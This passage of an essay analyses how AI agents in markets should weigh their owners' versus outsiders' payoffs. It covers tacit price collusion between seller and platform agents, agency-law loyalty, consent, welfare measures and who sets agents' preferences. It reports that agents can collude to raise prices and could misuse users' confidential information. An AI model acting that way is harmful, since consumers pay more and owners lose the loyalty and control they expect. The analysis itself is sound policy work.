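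Li and colleagues did not count it as collusion when agents pooled their orders to meet a supplier's minimum. Joint buying helps the sellers without raising prices for customers. Builders could similarly let agents share deliveries or supplier contacts with competitors but not agree on prices. This rule would be easier to apply than estimating every buyer's gain, but it would miss collusion that needs no agreement, as in Lee's market.

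Platforms can also take part in tacit collusion. In the simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), consumers gained 9.6% when only the sellers' agents learned and lost 27.0% when only the platform did. When both learned, consumers lost 37.1%, although the platform and sellers never communicated. A platform that enforces cooperation between its members may therefore have its own reasons to ignore the harm to consumers.

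None of these experiments gave sellers a prosocial weight, so they don't show how agents that count buyers' payoffs would set prices. The closest evidence is the pricing test by Lu and colleagues, in which Kantian agents charged less than selfish ones, although the Kantian formula predicted they would charge more.

### Loyalty to the owner

Counting outsiders protects them at some cost to the owner. An agent with λ = 2 will give up $1 of its owner's money whenever that brings other people more than $1.50. It will still bargain hard over a price, because a discount only moves money from the seller to the owner and leaves W unchanged. But if a late delivery would save the seller $2 and cost the owner $1, the agent would accept the delay even if the seller offered nothing in return.

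A human agent who did this might break the law. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains that under the American common law of agency, an agent has a duty to act loyally for the benefit of the person they represent, called the principal. The agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, support the other side in a deal, help the principal's competitors, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot owe this duty, but Kolt uses the duty as a model for designing and regulating AI agents.

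Even without prosocial preferences, agents are not loyal to their users by default. Kolt notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that an agent could use its user's confidential information to create marketing or train new models. A developer could also call an agent prosocial when the "others" it favours are the developer's business partners.

Consent removes much of the conflict. Agency law lets an agent serve a third party's interests if the principal agrees, so an owner who understands what an agent will give up and deploys it anyway has little ground for complaint. An owner who has never looked at the default settings has not given this consent. Kolt discusses a duty to tell users about possible conflicts of interest, and a presumption that an agent is disloyal unless it explains how its actions help the user. An agent could also ask before making a large sacrifice,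 though frequent questions would defeat the purpose of delegating.

Many people are reluctant to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. In a study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), whose figures Lu and colleagues reproduce, about three-quarters of respondents considered it moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. But when respondents imagined riding with a family member, they rated their willingness to buy a car that saved the most lives at about 27 out of 100, compared with 46 for a car that always protected its passengers. Conitzer points out that selling "selfish" cars may therefore save more lives overall, because more people would switch to a safer technology.

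Suppose that, over a fixed distance, human drivers cause 10 deaths, cars that put passengers first cause 5, and cars that minimise total deaths cause 4. If 80% of drivers would switch to the passenger-first car but only 20% to the car that minimises total deaths, introducing the passenger-first car cuts deaths to 6, while introducing the other cuts them only to 8.8. By the same reasoning, a modest λ that most owners accept may do more good than a high one that few will deploy.

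Owners may also gain from agents that are not entirely loyal in each encounter, as long as other people's agents behave the same way. Suppose an agent can spend $1 of its owner's money to save another owner $3, and each owner is equally often on either side. If every agent does this, owners gain $1 per encounter on average. If only a share x of other agents do, an owner with a cooperative agent averages

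(3x − 1) / 2

which is positive when x is above one third. As in the agent-design game, an owner still does better with a selfish agent, so owners may want a common standard that none of them has a reason to keep. The calculation also assumes that owners take turns. A small supplier whose agent always makes the concession and never receives one loses $1 every time, however cooperative everyone else is.

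### Who gets what

A sum of payoffs does not show that supplier's position. It can also fail to reveal collusion. If all ten buyers in the earlier market valued the product at $12, they would all buy at either price, and the total payoff would be $80 either way. Charging $10 would only move $30 from the buyers to the sellers, so an agent would have no reason under W to object.

Other measures lead agents towards different outcomes. Suppose the agents of two owners who share a server can agree on one of these schedules:

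| Schedule | First owner's payoff | Second owner's payoff | Sum | Lower payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Agents that maximise the sum of the payoffs choose A, those that maximise the lowest payoff choose B, and those that care only about equal shares choose C, although both owners would do better under B. A builder can avoid this by having the agents maximise the sum minus only part of the gap between the owners' payoffs. If they subtract half the gap, A scores 8, B 8.5 and C 6, so they choose B.

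The measure also affects whether agents cooperate. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma maximises u + λM, where M is the lower of the two payoffs. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3λ from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it cooperates once λ exceeds 2/3, a third of the threshold when M is the sum of the payoffs. Against a defector, it gets 0 from cooperating and 1 + λ from defecting, so it always defects. Inequity aversion involves the same trade-off.

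In the market where every buyer values the product at $12, the worst-off measure does rank collusion as worse, because each buyer gains $5 at the lower price and only $2 at the higher one. However, the measure counts only gains from the trade. If the sellers were struggling street traders and the buyers large companies, someone who cared about the worst off might want the higher price. An agent that sees only prices and sales cannot tell whether the buyers or the sellers are worse off.

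All these measures require one owner's payoff to be comparable with another's. If the second owner in the server example reported payoffs in units a fifth as large, its figures would become 10, 25 and 15. B would now have the highest sum and A would do best on the worst-off measure, although the schedules had not changed. Money provides a common unit, but $10 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Owners also have a reason to exaggerate, because if the agents maximise the sum, the second owner here can raise its true payoff from 2 to 5 by inflating its reports.

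Differences in agents' capabilities can add to inequality between their owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and warns that this advantage could grow as agents bargain more often. Even when two agents cooperate to make the best possible deal, most of the gain may go to the owner who could afford the better model.

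### Who chooses the preferences

In an open system, nobody has the authority to decide whose payoffs count or how to compare them. Owners can decide what their agents may give up, but they can't consent on behalf of the buyers or competitors their agents affect.

Conitzer suggests asking a sample of stakeholders what an agent should pursue and combining their answers. People might find it hard to put an absolute value on an outcome, so he would ask for comparisons, such as how many units of B are worth one unit of A. The answers also have to be consistent, so if one A is worth two Bs and one B is worth three Cs, one A should be worth six Cs. This gives agents a common scale, but somebody still has to decide whom to ask and how to combine conflicting answers. The choice of stakeholders would itself be controversial for an agent that trades across many countries.

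A few developers make many of these choices, sometimes without intending to. Lee gave every model the same instructions, but Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run, and these opening prices helped determine what buyers paid. If thousands of shops used one of these models, its developer would influence prices in all of them without having chosen a pricing policy. A mistake in the model's preferences would also affect every shop at once.

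Shared preferences help strangers' agents cooperate in using a lake or a server, but Keppo and colleagues found that similar objectives and information can also help sellers collude. A developer that wants the benefits without the collusion has to build concern for outsiders into the agents, even though the customers who pay for the agents may prefer ones that ignore outsiders.

Competition between developers protects owners somewhat, because an owner who dislikes an agent's preferences can choose another agent. It protects people on the other side of the deal much less. A shopper cannot replace the shop's agent, and developers that compete for shops' business have a reason to offer agents that keep prices high. Developers could publish whose interests their agents count and let outsiders test the agents in simulated markets. That would make it easier to challenge the developers' choice of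 whose interests count, but shoppers would still have no say in it.
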